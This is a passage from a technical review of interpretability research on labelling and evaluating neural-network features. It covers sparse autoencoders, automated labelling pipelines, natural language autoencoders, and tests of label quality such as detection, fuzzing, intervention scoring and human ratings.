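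These standards are equivalent if each SAE reconstructs its model's activations perfectly and no two lists of features decode to the same activations. SAEs fail the second condition because their dictionaries have more directions than the space has dimensions. In tests, training SAEs to meet one standard did not reliably make them meet the other. A defender of the translation account therefore has to say whether translating whole states is enough or whether individual features must also correspond.

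Dhimoila and colleagues also distinguish matching individual inputs from matching overall distributions. For example, swapping heads and tails leaves the distribution of a fair coin's results unchanged but gets every flip wrong. On real data, matching distributions alone failed to pair inputs correctly, but supplying the correct pairs for as little as 1% of the data fixed this.

They combined scores for translation and concept consistency into one alignment score and checked it against human judgement. People saw the images that most strongly activated a feature in one domain, then chose which of two other sets of images came from the matching feature in another domain. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high for features with high alignment scores as for features with low ones, and 2.75 times as high as for features from SAEs trained without any alignment. If people had been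 right half the time about the unaligned features, they would have been right about 73% of the time about the high-scoring ones, so people often couldn't see the match even when the score was high.

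## How features are given labels

To test whether a feature matches a human concept, researchers first have to choose a concept to compare it with, and a bad choice can make a consistent feature look like a poor match. They can compare two networks without naming anything in either one.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes top-down from bottom-up ways of matching features with concepts. Top-down methods, such as probes, start from a concept. *Concept activation vectors*, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, likewise derive a direction from examples with and without the concept. Researchers can also run both sets of examples through an SAE and pick the features whose activity differs most between the two sets. Bottom-up methods start from a feature and look for a name.

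### How both directions favour familiar concepts

A top-down search can miss concepts that nobody thought to look for, and it may also attach a familiar concept's name to something else. For example, the feature that differs most between passages with and without reasoning may only be active on phrases that go with reasoning, such as "let me check". Comparing the passages cannot correct the label, because "reasoning" was chosen before the search began. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that seem to stand for reasoning. They inserted tokens into text to see whether these alone could activate the features, and had a language model look for counterexamples. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that SAEs can favour simple patterns that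 merely occur alongside reasoning.

Bottom-up work avoids this problem, but it still needs a source of names. *Network Dissection* took its names from a fixed list, so a unit that tracked something not on the list could at best be given the nearest listed concept. According to a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, researchers have since moved to open-vocabulary labels, in which a language model writes whatever phrase seems to fit. Feldhus and Kopf warn that these labels are often too broad, change with the prompt and the model that writes them, and can't go beyond the concepts in the underlying data.

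Removing the list of concepts doesn't remove the bias toward human ones. The labelling model learned from human writing and will usually produce a plausible phrase even when none fits. It also isn't instructed to coin words, although Hewitt and colleagues recommend doing so for machine concepts.

Researchers add to the bias when they discard features with bad labels. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features accounting for the largest share of activity were systematically less interpretable than the rest. A collection of well-labelled features may therefore be a poor sample of the features the SAE uses most.

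### Explain, simulate, score

Until 2023, people mostly labelled neurons by reading examples themselves, which is hopeless for a network with hundreds of thousands of them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to OpenAI's GPT-4 and labelled all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. They used three steps:

1. *Explain.* GPT-4 receives passages that strongly activate the neuron, with the neuron's activity on each token, and writes a short label.
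2. *Simulate.* GPT-4 receives only the label and a passage, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. *Score.* The score is the correlation between the predictions and the neuron's real activity.

Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a label that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI said in its announcement of the work that the vast majority of labels scored poorly, that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", and that GPT-4 still wrote worse labels than people did. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and then revised its label based on how active the neuron was on them.

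Each label is a name that comes with a graded score. Feldhus and Kopf point out that the score depends on a second opaque model, so a score of 0.6 reflects how good GPT-4 is at guessing as well as how closely the neuron matches the named concept. A low score is even harder to interpret. OpenAI mentioned that a neuron might represent several concepts, or a single one that people don't understand or have no word for. A badly chosen label would also produce a low score.

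The labels also describe only when a neuron is active, not what it does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences.

### The standard pipeline

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted this approach to SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. The research group EleutherAI maintains their pipeline as Delphi, which has become the usual way to label features.

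1. *Collect activating text.* The researchers ran the model and its SAE on 10 million tokens, mostly web text, and recorded where each feature was active.
2. *Choose examples.* For each feature, they selected 40 passages of 32 tokens.
3. *Ask for a label.* The model Llama 3.1 70B received the passages, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and wrote a short description. For a feature active on phrases like "return to", "circle back" and "retreat", the description began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".
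4. *Check and revise.* A language model tests whether the label separates passages that activate the feature from ones that don't. Researchers can then drop the bad labels or have them rewritten.

A feature may have no label simply because the text chosen in the first step rarely or never activates it. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 30% of the features in each layer were active no more than 200 times in the sample, and 15% were never active. When Paulo and colleagues used text closer to the SAE's training data, those figures fell to 15% and 1%. They also expect the pipeline to do badly on features that depend on a longer stretch of text than its short passages provide.

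This method is attractive mainly because it is cheap. Labelling a million features this way cost about $200. EleutherAI had earlier estimated $1,300 for 1.5 million features of GPT-2, compared with about $200,000 for previous methods. Public sites such as Neuronpedia can therefore offer labels for very large numbers of features.

Paulo and colleagues think a label should work as a yes-or-no classifier. They reason that a typical SAE feature is active in fewer than 0.01% of contexts, so predicting its activity mostly means predicting whether it is active at all. Such a label can still match a feature partially, with imperfect precision and recall, but it can't distinguish a feature that responds weakly to something from one that responds strongly.

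### What the strongest examples leave out

Suppose a feature is active on 2,000 tokens of a large text, with strengths up to 10.

| Strength | Tokens | What the passages are about |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 40 | Volcanic eruptions |
| 5–8 | 160 | Burst pipes, geysers, oil-well blowouts |
| 2–5 | 600 | Riots, epidemics, bursts of applause |
| 0–2 | 1,200 | No obvious pattern |

A language model given only the feature's ten strongest examples will label it "volcanic eruptions". This label is clear and specific, but it fits only 2% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Even when each token is weighted by the midpoint of its strength band, eruptions account for only about 8% of the feature's total activity.

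Now suppose the model is given 40 examples drawn at random from the whole range. On average, fewer than one will be about a volcano, and 24 will have no obvious pattern. The label might now be "sudden events", which fits 40% of the feature's activations. But the feature is inactive on much of the text about sudden events. If it is active on only 800 of 4,000 such tokens, the label has a recall of 20%. The narrow label has a recall of 80% if the text has 50 tokens about eruptions and the feature is active on 40 of them.

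Neither label is exactly wrong. The narrow one passes the test that Beckmann and Queloz apply to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because the feature being labeled reaches its strongest activity only on volcanoes. A defender of the narrow label could say that the weaker activity reflects how much other events resemble an eruption. But the rest of the network receives the weaker activity too, so a label that ignores it may lead to poor predictions of the feature's effects. The most accurate label would be something like "strongly active on volcanic eruptions, moderately on other physical bursts, weakly on social outbreaks", which is the only one of the three that describes a match in degrees.

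Real features show the same trade-off. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on a feature's strongest examples tend to be concise but miss much of its activity. Labels based on random examples covered more of that activity, sometimes at the expense of the strongest examples. Sampling evenly across ten levels of the activation distribution could make the label too broad to mean much. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who studied SAE features in the small model Gemma 2 2B, report that the strongest activations often look clean, while the lower ones, more than 98% of the total, are much noisier.

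They also read Delphi's labels for 50 features and judged 19 of them inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and another seven described the input when the feature was better explained by its effect on the output. Three were unclear or far too long, including an 89-word list of days and times for a feature they summarised in 14 words. The other two were false, including "short substrings" for a feature active on tokens ending in "u".

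Similar examples can also make a label too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia had labelled as third-person singular verbs, but that was actually active on the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the label was true of the examples, just as "orange things" is true of Freiesleben's basketballs. To narrow the label, the labelling model needed examples of other verbs that left the feature inactive, rather than more examples of the same kind.

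### Labels that survive testing

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, test each label on sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. Random text is nearly useless for finding labels that are too broad. If someone had labelled the volcano feature "geology", a passage about limestone would reveal the mistake, but a recipe or a football report would not.

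They also replace the single phrase with a structured label made of separate components, and refine it step by step through a tree of revisions. Such a label can describe a feature that covers part of one concept and part of another, which a single name can't. This is one kind of partial match, but a list of components doesn't show how strongly the feature responds to each.

In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) let a language model run the experiments. GPT-5 reads a feature's ten strongest examples and proposes four hypotheses. For each one, it writes new text that should activate the feature, runs the text through the network and checks the result. It then accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or tries a different test. Finally, it combines the accepted hypotheses into one label.

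Neuronpedia had labelled one feature as English negative contractions using "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found no activity, and narrowed the label to the ending of "can't". Another feature had a label about land-based habitats, animals and planets. SAGE labelled it as strongly active on the exact word "terrestrial", strongly to moderately active on the fragment "restrial", and weakly active on "aquatic" when it appeared in a list beside "terrestrial". SAGE comes closer than any other feature-labelling method to stating a match in degrees.

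Han and colleagues found that text written from SAGE's labels activated the features more reliably than text written from Neuronpedia's. In the deepest layer they tested in the open model GPT-OSS-20b, accuracy on this test was 0.67 with SAGE's labels, up from 0.12 with Neuronpedia's. Accuracy in predicting the features' activity on existing text improved less, from 0.52 to 0.68 in that layer and not at all in one layer of another model. The exact figures don't mean much with only ten features per layer, but SAGE's advantage is fairly consistent.

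Three of Han and colleagues' four example labels are about particular strings of letters, where Neuronpedia had described something more general. "Hates" fits this pattern too. These cases are hand-picked, so they don't show that most concept labels are really about words, but they suggest that a label naming an idea deserves more suspicion than one naming a word, at least until someone has tested the feature on the same idea in different words.

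SAGE still bases its hypotheses on the examples that activate a feature most strongly, so it may never test anything far from them. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that could also sample weaker activations and steer the model. Across 27 features, the agent's labels averaged 81.6% on automated tests, compared with 83.8% for Delphi's labels and 67.6% for labels written by human interpretability researchers.

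The human result probably reflects the tests more than the labels. For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on a test of whether a language model could use it to pick out activating passages. The human label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. The researchers think that such qualifications make a label more accurate but harder for the testing model to apply. They also noticed their agent drifting towards Delphi's style as they adjusted its instructions, because that style scored well. If this is right, revising labels to improve their scores will tend to remove the qualifications that express a partial match. The sample is small, though, and a fairly weak model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did both the labelling and the testing.

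### Turning a feature directly into words

A feature's direction is a list of numbers in the same format as the model's activations, so it can be inserted into the model directly. The 2024 post *Self-explaining SAE features* describes inserting the direction in place of a word and asking the model what it means. Meng and colleagues' SAEVerbalizer builds on this by adding a feature's decoder direction to the activations of a fixed prompt and training the model's later layers to write the feature's label. After training, it needs no example passages.

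A version of Google's Gemma 3 27B was trained on 48,000 features with labels from Neuronpedia. A language model then judged whether the trained model's labels for new features agreed with Neuronpedia's. They agreed for 52.3% of 1,000 features, and for 80.5% of a set of 200 features that the SAE's training prioritizes. Without training, the same model's labels agreed less than 3% of the time, so it clearly learned to extract something from a feature's direction alone.

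It is less clear that the verbaliser learned what the features mean. Neuronpedia's labels come from each feature's strongest examples, so the verbaliser learned to predict the kind of label those examples produce. Meng and colleagues also filtered the training and main test sets to remove features whose examples lacked a coherent pattern. The verbaliser was therefore trained almost entirely on features with a good human name, and there is little reason to trust it on a feature without one. Still, it doesn't only copy Neuronpedia's labels. For a feature that Neuronpedia had labelled as lasting, enduring or eternal states, the verbaliser wrote "forever", the word on which the feature was most active.

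The verbaliser outputs only a name. When Meng and colleagues added a feature for love and a feature for coffee in equal amounts, it wrote "love of coffee", so it can combine concepts. But when they varied the strength of a single added feature from half the usual level to five times that level, agreement with Neuronpedia stayed between about 50% and 54%. The text seems to depend far more on which feature is present than on how strong it is. *SAEExplainer* trains a similar model but uses the features' real activity to decide which labels are better. This should improve accuracy, but the descriptions still don't express degrees.

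### Translating a whole activation into English

*Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) do not use a dictionary of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced them at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA writes text instead of an SAE's list of features, so "an English description takes the place of the code" (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026).

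An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs. The *reconstructor* receives only those paragraphs and tries to produce h again. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to a good reconstruction. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

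FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstruction gives an error of 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The Anthropic NLAs reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

This is translation into English and back, so the FVE is a natural candidate for measuring partial translation. However, it covers everything the model represents at one token, not a single concept. The missing 20–40% also may not be alien, because the text is limited to about 500 tokens and the FVE was still rising slowly with more training. A higher FVE doesn't always mean a more informative text either. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models but did best on four of five tests of what its texts revealed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that some information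 may be impossible to put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour trained into a model.

A high FVE can be misleading because the verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code in which English words no longer have their English meanings. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence that the reconstructor relies mostly on the words' ordinary meanings.

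That meaning depends partly on a stage before the main reconstruction training, in which the researchers taught both models with summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. In early runs without this stage, some texts became gibberish even as the FVE improved. So NLAs describe activations in familiar terms partly because they first learn from summaries written in those terms.

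NLAs can also produce false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one output named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than claims that appeared only once. Deleting a true claim generally worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to identify individual errors.

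A more basic worry is that the verbaliser may guess the surrounding text and describe that instead of what the model represents. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested models that had each learned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. When three of them processed the same text, the same verbaliser produced three different answers. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3-8B usually judged facts such as a writer's native language more accurately from an NLA's descriptions of its activations than from the essay itself. Both results are hard to explain if the verbaliser only rewrites the text.

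Both directions of search are also used for labelling. An NLA produces a description without being told what to look for. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines an *activation oracle* as a model trained to answer a question about an activation, such as whether the text is in French. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the question could shift their oracles' scores by about 10%. They also consider an unprompted mention of a concept stronger evidence than an oracle's answer, because the question itself suggests a plausible guess.

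An NLA's text can list several themes, but it doesn't show how much of the activation each one accounts for. It may also fail to mention what an activation lacks. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) built activations by adding and subtracting words, as in the textbook sum "king − man + woman", which should give the target "queen". The descriptions usually named the target but rarely mentioned the subtracted word.

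*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) presents a graded method. It proposes candidate phrases, derives a direction from each one, and scores how well that direction matches the activation in competition with other vocabulary. It then ranks the phrases, so one concept can have strong support and another weak support. The method can only rank phrases on its candidate list, so a concept without a name will appear, at best, as modest support for the nearest named concepts.

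## How labels are tested

A labelling model will write a fluent label for almost any feature, so researchers need a way to find the bad labels. In most tests, a second language model tries to predict the feature's behaviour from the label. A label can support good predictions of one kind and poor predictions of another, so no single score measures how well it fits.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation, in which a language model predicts a feature's activity on every token, is expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that simulating 100,000 features with the open model Llama 70B would cost between $3,600 and $18,700. They designed two tests that cost less than $700 each:

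- *Detection*: the scoring model reads the label and several passages, and decides for each passage whether the feature is active anywhere in it.
- *Fuzzing*: the passages have some tokens marked, and the scoring model decides whether the feature is active on the marked tokens.

Each feature's label was tested on 100 passages that activated the feature, spread evenly over ten levels of activity, and 100 that didn't, so guessing would be right half the time. The median label for an SAE feature of Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 76% on fuzzing and 74% on detection, while random labels scored 51% on both.

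These tests can disagree sharply about a label that is too broad. The pipeline labelled one feature "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" and noted that the tone was often formal. The feature is active on "is" in "For instance, this is technically correct syntax", and on the verb in a sentence that begins "This is needed because".

In fuzzing, the scoring model identifies the marked word "is" as a linking verb and correctly answers yes. When other kinds of words are marked, it can correctly answer no. The label scored 90%.

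In detection, no words are marked, and nearly every English passage contains a linking verb. The scoring model incorrectly predicted that the feature was inactive on both sentences above and active on a passage about spending money to prevent larger problems. The label scored 43%, worse than guessing. It identifies the right kind of word but says almost nothing about the contexts in which that word activates the feature.

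A label that lacks detail about tokens can also score well on fuzzing. Another label, about web addresses that contain a query, scored 97% on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the scoring model had to work out which parts of each address activated the feature. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test. When people rated 81 labels on a four-point scale, their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

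Half the test passages activate the feature, but such passages are rare in ordinary text, so a label with a high detection score can still have very low precision there. Choosing the non-activating passages at random also makes the tests too easy, so Paulo and colleagues suggest using harder ones that activate features with similar directions.

### Error rates of the best early labels

An early audit showed how much a test with few near misses can overlook. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined 300 GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI had labelled using GPT-4. All 300 labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8, a level few of OpenAI's labels reached.

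For each neuron's label, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that the label covered and put each one in a sentence. The researchers checked whether these sentences activated the neuron. They also collected real text that did activate the neuron and checked whether the label covered it. On average, recall was 64% and precision was 50%, though Huang and colleagues use the two terms the other way round. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on the word "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

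They explain that such labels could have scored well because OpenAI's test rarely included text that would expose their mistakes. For example, a neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the label "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Only a passage containing "2001" would expose the mistake. If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score. In the direct test, half of the examples would be "2001", and the neuron would not activate on them, so recall would be 50%.

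Some of the errors may depend on how the label is read. Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks, and more than 30% of OpenAI's labels contained the phrase "related to". A neuron could match such a label perfectly on one reading and only partly on another. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a programming language instead, which would remove the ambiguity. However, a concept such as "sarcasm" seems hard to express as a program.

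### Separate scores for separate faults

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give each label four scores, using a language model to write and rate the test passages.

| Quality | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether text written from the label activates the feature more than random text does |
| Responsiveness | Whether real passages containing the concept activate the feature more than passages without it |
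| Purity | Whether the concept is present in the passages that activate the feature most |
| Faithfulness | Whether changing the feature's activity makes the model write about the concept more often |

Clarity and responsiveness both equal |2 × AUROC − 1|, so guessing scores 0 and an AUROC of 0.9 scores 0.8. Purity averages precision over all possible cut-offs. For faithfulness, the researchers set the feature to zero and measure the share of continuations that express the concept, R₀. They then try various other settings and take the highest share, R:

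faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

If the share rises from 10% to 28%, faithfulness is 0.18/0.90, or 0.2. If no setting raises the share, it is 0.

One feature was active on the expression "under someone's belt", as in "several victories under your belt", but its label was "belt". Clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing. Responsiveness and purity were high because the real passages that activated the feature contained the word. The low clarity score shows that the label is too broad, but a researcher who looked only at responsiveness and purity would probably keep it.

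For SAE features in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the average scores depended on where the labels came from:

| Source of the label | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Puri and colleagues, from strongly activating text | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| The ten words the feature promotes most | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

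Labels that described the input better did not improve faithfulness. Labels taken from the words a feature promotes had the highest faithfulness and the lowest clarity.

FADE's rating model sorts real passages into those that clearly express the concept, those that partly express it and those that don't, and the researchers discard the middle group. Responsiveness and purity therefore measure only how well the label fits the clear cases. Discarding the partial matches is understandable, because judges agree least about them. When GPT-4o rated a concept as partly present, the smaller GPT-4o mini gave the same rating only 45% of the time, compared with 93% for absent concepts and 79% for clearly present ones.

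*SFAL* (Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues, 2025) avoids rating most passages by comparing two sets of neighbours for each feature: the features whose labels have similar meanings, and the features that tend to be active at the same time. A feature labelled "coffee", for example, should usually occur with features labelled "espresso" and "café". If it usually occurs with features for tax law instead, the label is probably wrong.

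Like other second-order similarity measures, neighbourhood agreement can miss swapped labels. If someone swapped the labels "coffee" and "tea", the neighbours would hardly change, so the score would probably stay high even though both labels were wrong. Features with similar meanings may also rarely occur together. For example, a text about a male college senior needn't mention a female one. The method seems best suited to finding suspicious labels to check with a more demanding test.

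### What a feature does to the output

Apart from faithfulness, all these scores concern what activates a feature, and a label that fits a feature's inputs may not fit its effects.

Paulo and colleagues' *intervention scoring* covers the output. They let the model write one text normally and another with the feature turned up, then measure how much more probable the label seems to a scoring model after it reads the second text:

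score = average of [log P(label | steered text) − log P(label | normal text)]

If the steered text makes the label twice as probable, the label's log probability rises by log 2, or about 0.69. The test compares only interventions that shift the model's next-word probabilities by the same amount, because a strong enough intervention makes any model repeat one word, which is easy to label.

One feature caused Gemma to write words about reputation, but no simple description of its inputs worked well, and its detection score was only 0.6. Across features, fuzzing scores and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation, so some features that look uninterpretable from their inputs are easy to label by their effects.

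In 2023, Huang and colleagues had already found a gap between input and output. In one task, they had the model complete "The year after 2023 is" but replaced some neurons' activity with the values from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time.

Huang and colleagues found that neurons chosen because GPT-4's labels mentioned the right concept usually had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Choosing neurons whose activity correlated with the concept gave a much larger effect. In the first layer, the 20% with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect. The neurons therefore carried the information, but the labels were poor guides to which ones did. In no task was changing a single neuron enough, which suggests that it was a mistake to look for "the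 neuron for years".

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on artificial languages. They knew exactly which rules had generated the data, so poor labels can't explain their results. One of the languages was arithmetic in which the operator comes first, so that "+ 3 5" means 3 + 5. To write valid expressions, a network has to track how many operands are still missing, which is two after "+" and one after "+ 3". The networks produced valid strings more than 99% of the time.

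One SAE feature was active exactly when one expression was missing. The researchers fixed this feature at zero, at its maximum and at minus its maximum while the network completed unfinished sequences. In the four examples they report, the sequences needed four, one, two and eight more expressions, and the network wrote the right number at every setting. In a network trained on simple English sentences, changing a feature active only on adjectives had essentially no effect on how many adjectives the network wrote.

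The network must keep some kind of count, or it couldn't finish its expressions. The experiment shows that this feature doesn't control the count. The count may be spread over other features that the researchers didn't change, much as other units still carried information about sentiment when Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron. Menon and colleagues argue that SAE training should reward features for affecting the output, and in preliminary tests this often produced features that did.

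### Labels drawn from the output

One remedy is to look at a feature's effects when writing its label. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes two ways to do this. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into word scores, which gives the words the feature promotes or suppresses. The second increases the feature's activation and records which words' scores change most. A language model then writes a label from the list of words.

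Each label was tested separately against the feature's inputs and its outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the second five. For the output test, texts were generated while steering the feature and each of two random features. A judge then had to pick the set of texts that matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

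Labels based on activating text scored higher on the input test, while labels based on promoted words scored higher on the output test, often by wide margins, up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels that combined both usually scored best on both tests. Even then, labels for the easier group of features passed the output test only about 66% of the time, and the researchers describe that test as fairly noisy.

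They also read both labels for 100 SAE features:

| Relation between input label and output label | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| Output label is a more general version of the input label | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

This probably overstates the agreement, because the comparison covered labels that had passed both tests.

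For example, one feature combines two concepts. It is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance, and it makes the model write about war. Neither "business competition" nor "war" is a good label alone, but together they suggest an intelligible pattern of phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

A feature might be active on text about business competition and promote words about war. Requiring the same concept for input and output would rule this feature out, even though people can understand it. It seems better for the label to say which concept the feature responds to and which it promotes. For some purposes only one of these matters. The input concept matters for detecting mentions of coffee, and the output concept for making the model write about it.

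For a *network* to have the concept of coffee in Freiesleben's sense, it must both recognise coffee and use that information. A network that only recognised coffee would have at best part of the concept. But one feature could recognise coffee in the input while another promotes words about it in the output. Recognition and use then need to match the concept across the network, so a single feature's failure at one of them shows little about whether the network has the concept.

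### Good scores without learning

A label that fits a feature well doesn't necessarily show that the network learned the concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by scoring features from networks that hadn't learned anything.

The researchers used Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, and in others they used the weights from before training. They trained new SAEs on each version, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features per SAE, and tested the labels with fuzzing.

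Scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. As a control, the researchers replaced each word's embedding in the trained network with new random numbers every time the word occurred, and scores fell almost to chance.

The control result may arise because a random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "coffee" that comes from the text rather than from training. Features in the random networks tended to be active on one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those in the trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every set of scores with those from a random network and measuring how abstract the features are.

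A good fuzzing score is therefore evidence that a label describes the text that activates a feature, but not that the network learned the concept. The first and weakest claim about the sentiment neuron required only that the label describe the text.

The tests can also give surprisingly low scores for features of a trained network. In a small experiment in 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 40 features of Google's Gemma 3 27B from their five strongest examples. In both detection and fuzzing, the labels were on average no better than chance at separating each feature's next ten examples from examples that activated other features. Labels based on descriptions from a natural language autoencoder did no better.

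One label mentioned Redbubble, a website for selling printed designs. The feature's three strongest examples were about earning money there. The fourth came from a honey shop's list of common questions, and later ones included notes on a software fix and an article about a bandit in India. The label described three examples, all among the five used to write it. With only 40 features, the experiment can't show how common this is, or whether the problem was mostly with the labels or the tests.

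### What human ratings measure

Tests with human raters can go wrong in similar ways. In the usual crowdsourced test, people see the images that most strongly activate a neuron and rate how well the label fits them. This measures only the label's precision at the neuron's highest activations, so a label can get a perfect score even if it is much broader than what the neuron responds to.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the correlation between a neuron's activity and the presence of a concept over all images. Labelling every image to test one label for one neuron would cost about $600. Raters were also wrong 13% of the time on five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard".

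When a concept is rare, errors at that rate produce far more wrong marks than right ones. Even if three raters independently say yes for a concept that appears in one image in 100, the chance that they are right is only about 75%. The researchers use this kind of calculation to weigh the ratings instead of taking a majority vote.

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues show raters mostly the images that a low-compute vision model predicts will matter, then correct for the uneven sampling. The CVPR 2026 version reports that better sampling cuts the number of images needed about 13-fold and better use of ratings cuts the number of ratings about threefold, for a total reduction of about 40-fold.

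The 2025 version compared labelling methods for two vision models, and the best labels overall were weighted lists such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". The weights give degrees of match, so this result is some evidence that graded labels describe neurons better than single names do.

Another common test shows people images that activate a feature and images that don't, and asks which of two new images also activates it. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that people can pass without understanding the feature. They replaced the activating images with ones from the middle of the feature's activation range, which carry almost no information about it. Accuracy should then have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another, apparently because people could rule out the wrong answer by working out what the feature was *not* about.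 The first network had looked more interpretable in earlier work, at 83% against 80%, but it ranks below the second when each score is compared with that network's new baseline.

Colin and colleagues therefore used tasks that people could not solve by eliminating wrong answers. People saw the images that activated a feature most strongly and where in those images it was active. They then either clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image or described it in their own words. The analysis covered SAE features from six vision models and 13,400 responses from 377 people.

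On a scale where 50 is chance, the clicks scored 86 for a model trained on ordinary labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose models. Descriptions of the newer models' features were also less accurate, and people agreed less about what the features showed. People were most confident about the features of Meta's DINOv2, but that model scored lowest for clicks and for agreement between descriptions. A feature can therefore seem to have an obvious name even when different people would name it differently.

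### Interpretable without a name

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, propose evaluating features without naming them. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell the examples that activate it from those that don't, even if the person can't say what the activating examples have in common.

The test uses five short passages. Four activate the feature and have the active tokens marked. The fifth is an intruder that doesn't activate the feature and has random tokens marked. The task is to find the intruder, and random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

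Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 SAE features of a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% when the passages came from the top tenth of the feature's activity. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven. Other people might do worse. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with Paulo and Belrose's.

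They also made a version in which all five passages activated the feature, one of them at a different strength. If features were simple on–off detectors for one concept, nobody could find the odd one out. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among four of the strongest 51% of the time, but found a strong example among four weak ones only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing. If the features measured the degree of a single quality, the two tasks should have been about equally easy. Most of these features therefore don't seem to be simple detectors, but half the activity doesn't necessarily mean half as much of the concept.

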